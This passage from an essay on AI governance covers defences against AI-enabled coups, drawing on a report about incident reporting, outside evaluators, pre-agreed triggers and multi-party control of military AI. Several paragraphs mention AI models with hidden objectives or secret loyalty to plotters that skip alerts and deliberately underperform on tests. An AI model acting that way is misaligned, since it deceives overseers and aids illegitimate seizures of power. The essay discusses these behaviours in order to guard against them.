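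Giving more people access to the facts therefore matters at least as much. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that companies share information about their models' abilities and uses with legislators from every major party, independent experts and many employees. Some of these people must also be free to speak, which Senators Wyden and Udall were not.

The report also suggests having AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This would replace some of the human witnesses that automation removes. It could also produce many false alarms, because lobbying and ordinary political strategy can look similar to planning a coup. And a system secretly loyal to the plotters would not send an alert.

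### Incident reporting and outside evaluators

A legal deadline for reporting incidents could reduce delays like the three to four months in Anthropic's case. It would need to cover models that companies use only internally, because a plot would probably begin with those. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025, companies had no duty to disclose what such models could do. A deadline works well for accidents, but a person planning a coup would not report it, so somebody else has to be able to check for plots.

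Outside evaluators need enough access to a model to find a hidden objective. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an experiment in which auditors searched a model for one. A team that could only use the model from outside failed to find it, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. Evaluators should therefore see both a company's finished models and how it trains them. They may still fail if the company is far ahead of them technically, or if a secretly loyal model deliberately does badly on tests.

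Hadshar warns that oversight giving officials more control over AI companies could make it easier for those officials to seize power themselves. Auditors who report to several parties and institutions would reduce that risk.

### Triggers agreed in advance

In an open or stepwise power grab, people can lose time arguing about whether a leader has crossed a line. They can save some of that time by deciding beforehand how to respond. South Korea's rule on lifting martial law, for example, gave legislators a clear goal in 2024. A legislature could also adopt a rule that lets members vote remotely in an emergency, which would make it much harder for soldiers or robots to stop the vote by occupying a building.

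Davidson and his coauthors suggest that no single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Some orders would need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. Armed forces would build their systems with AI from more than one company, so that a secret loyalty in one company's models could not affect every system. These rules take effect before a seizure of power, which matters most when the public would have only hours to react.

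A leader may try to remove such rules first. According to the report, some are hard for a leader to change alone, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service without the supplier's consent. The Anthropic dispute shows how weak that protection can be when the government can buy from a rival. Limits that every supplier shares, or that a legislature writes into law, would be harder to avoid.

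Expiry dates are another kind of trigger, since a leader must win a new vote to keep a power. But a practice can continue after the law authorizing it expires, as surveillance did when Section 702 lapsed. A law on emergency uses of AI would therefore have to end permission to run the systems on the same day as the power itself, and give someone outside the government the technical means to check that the systems had stopped.
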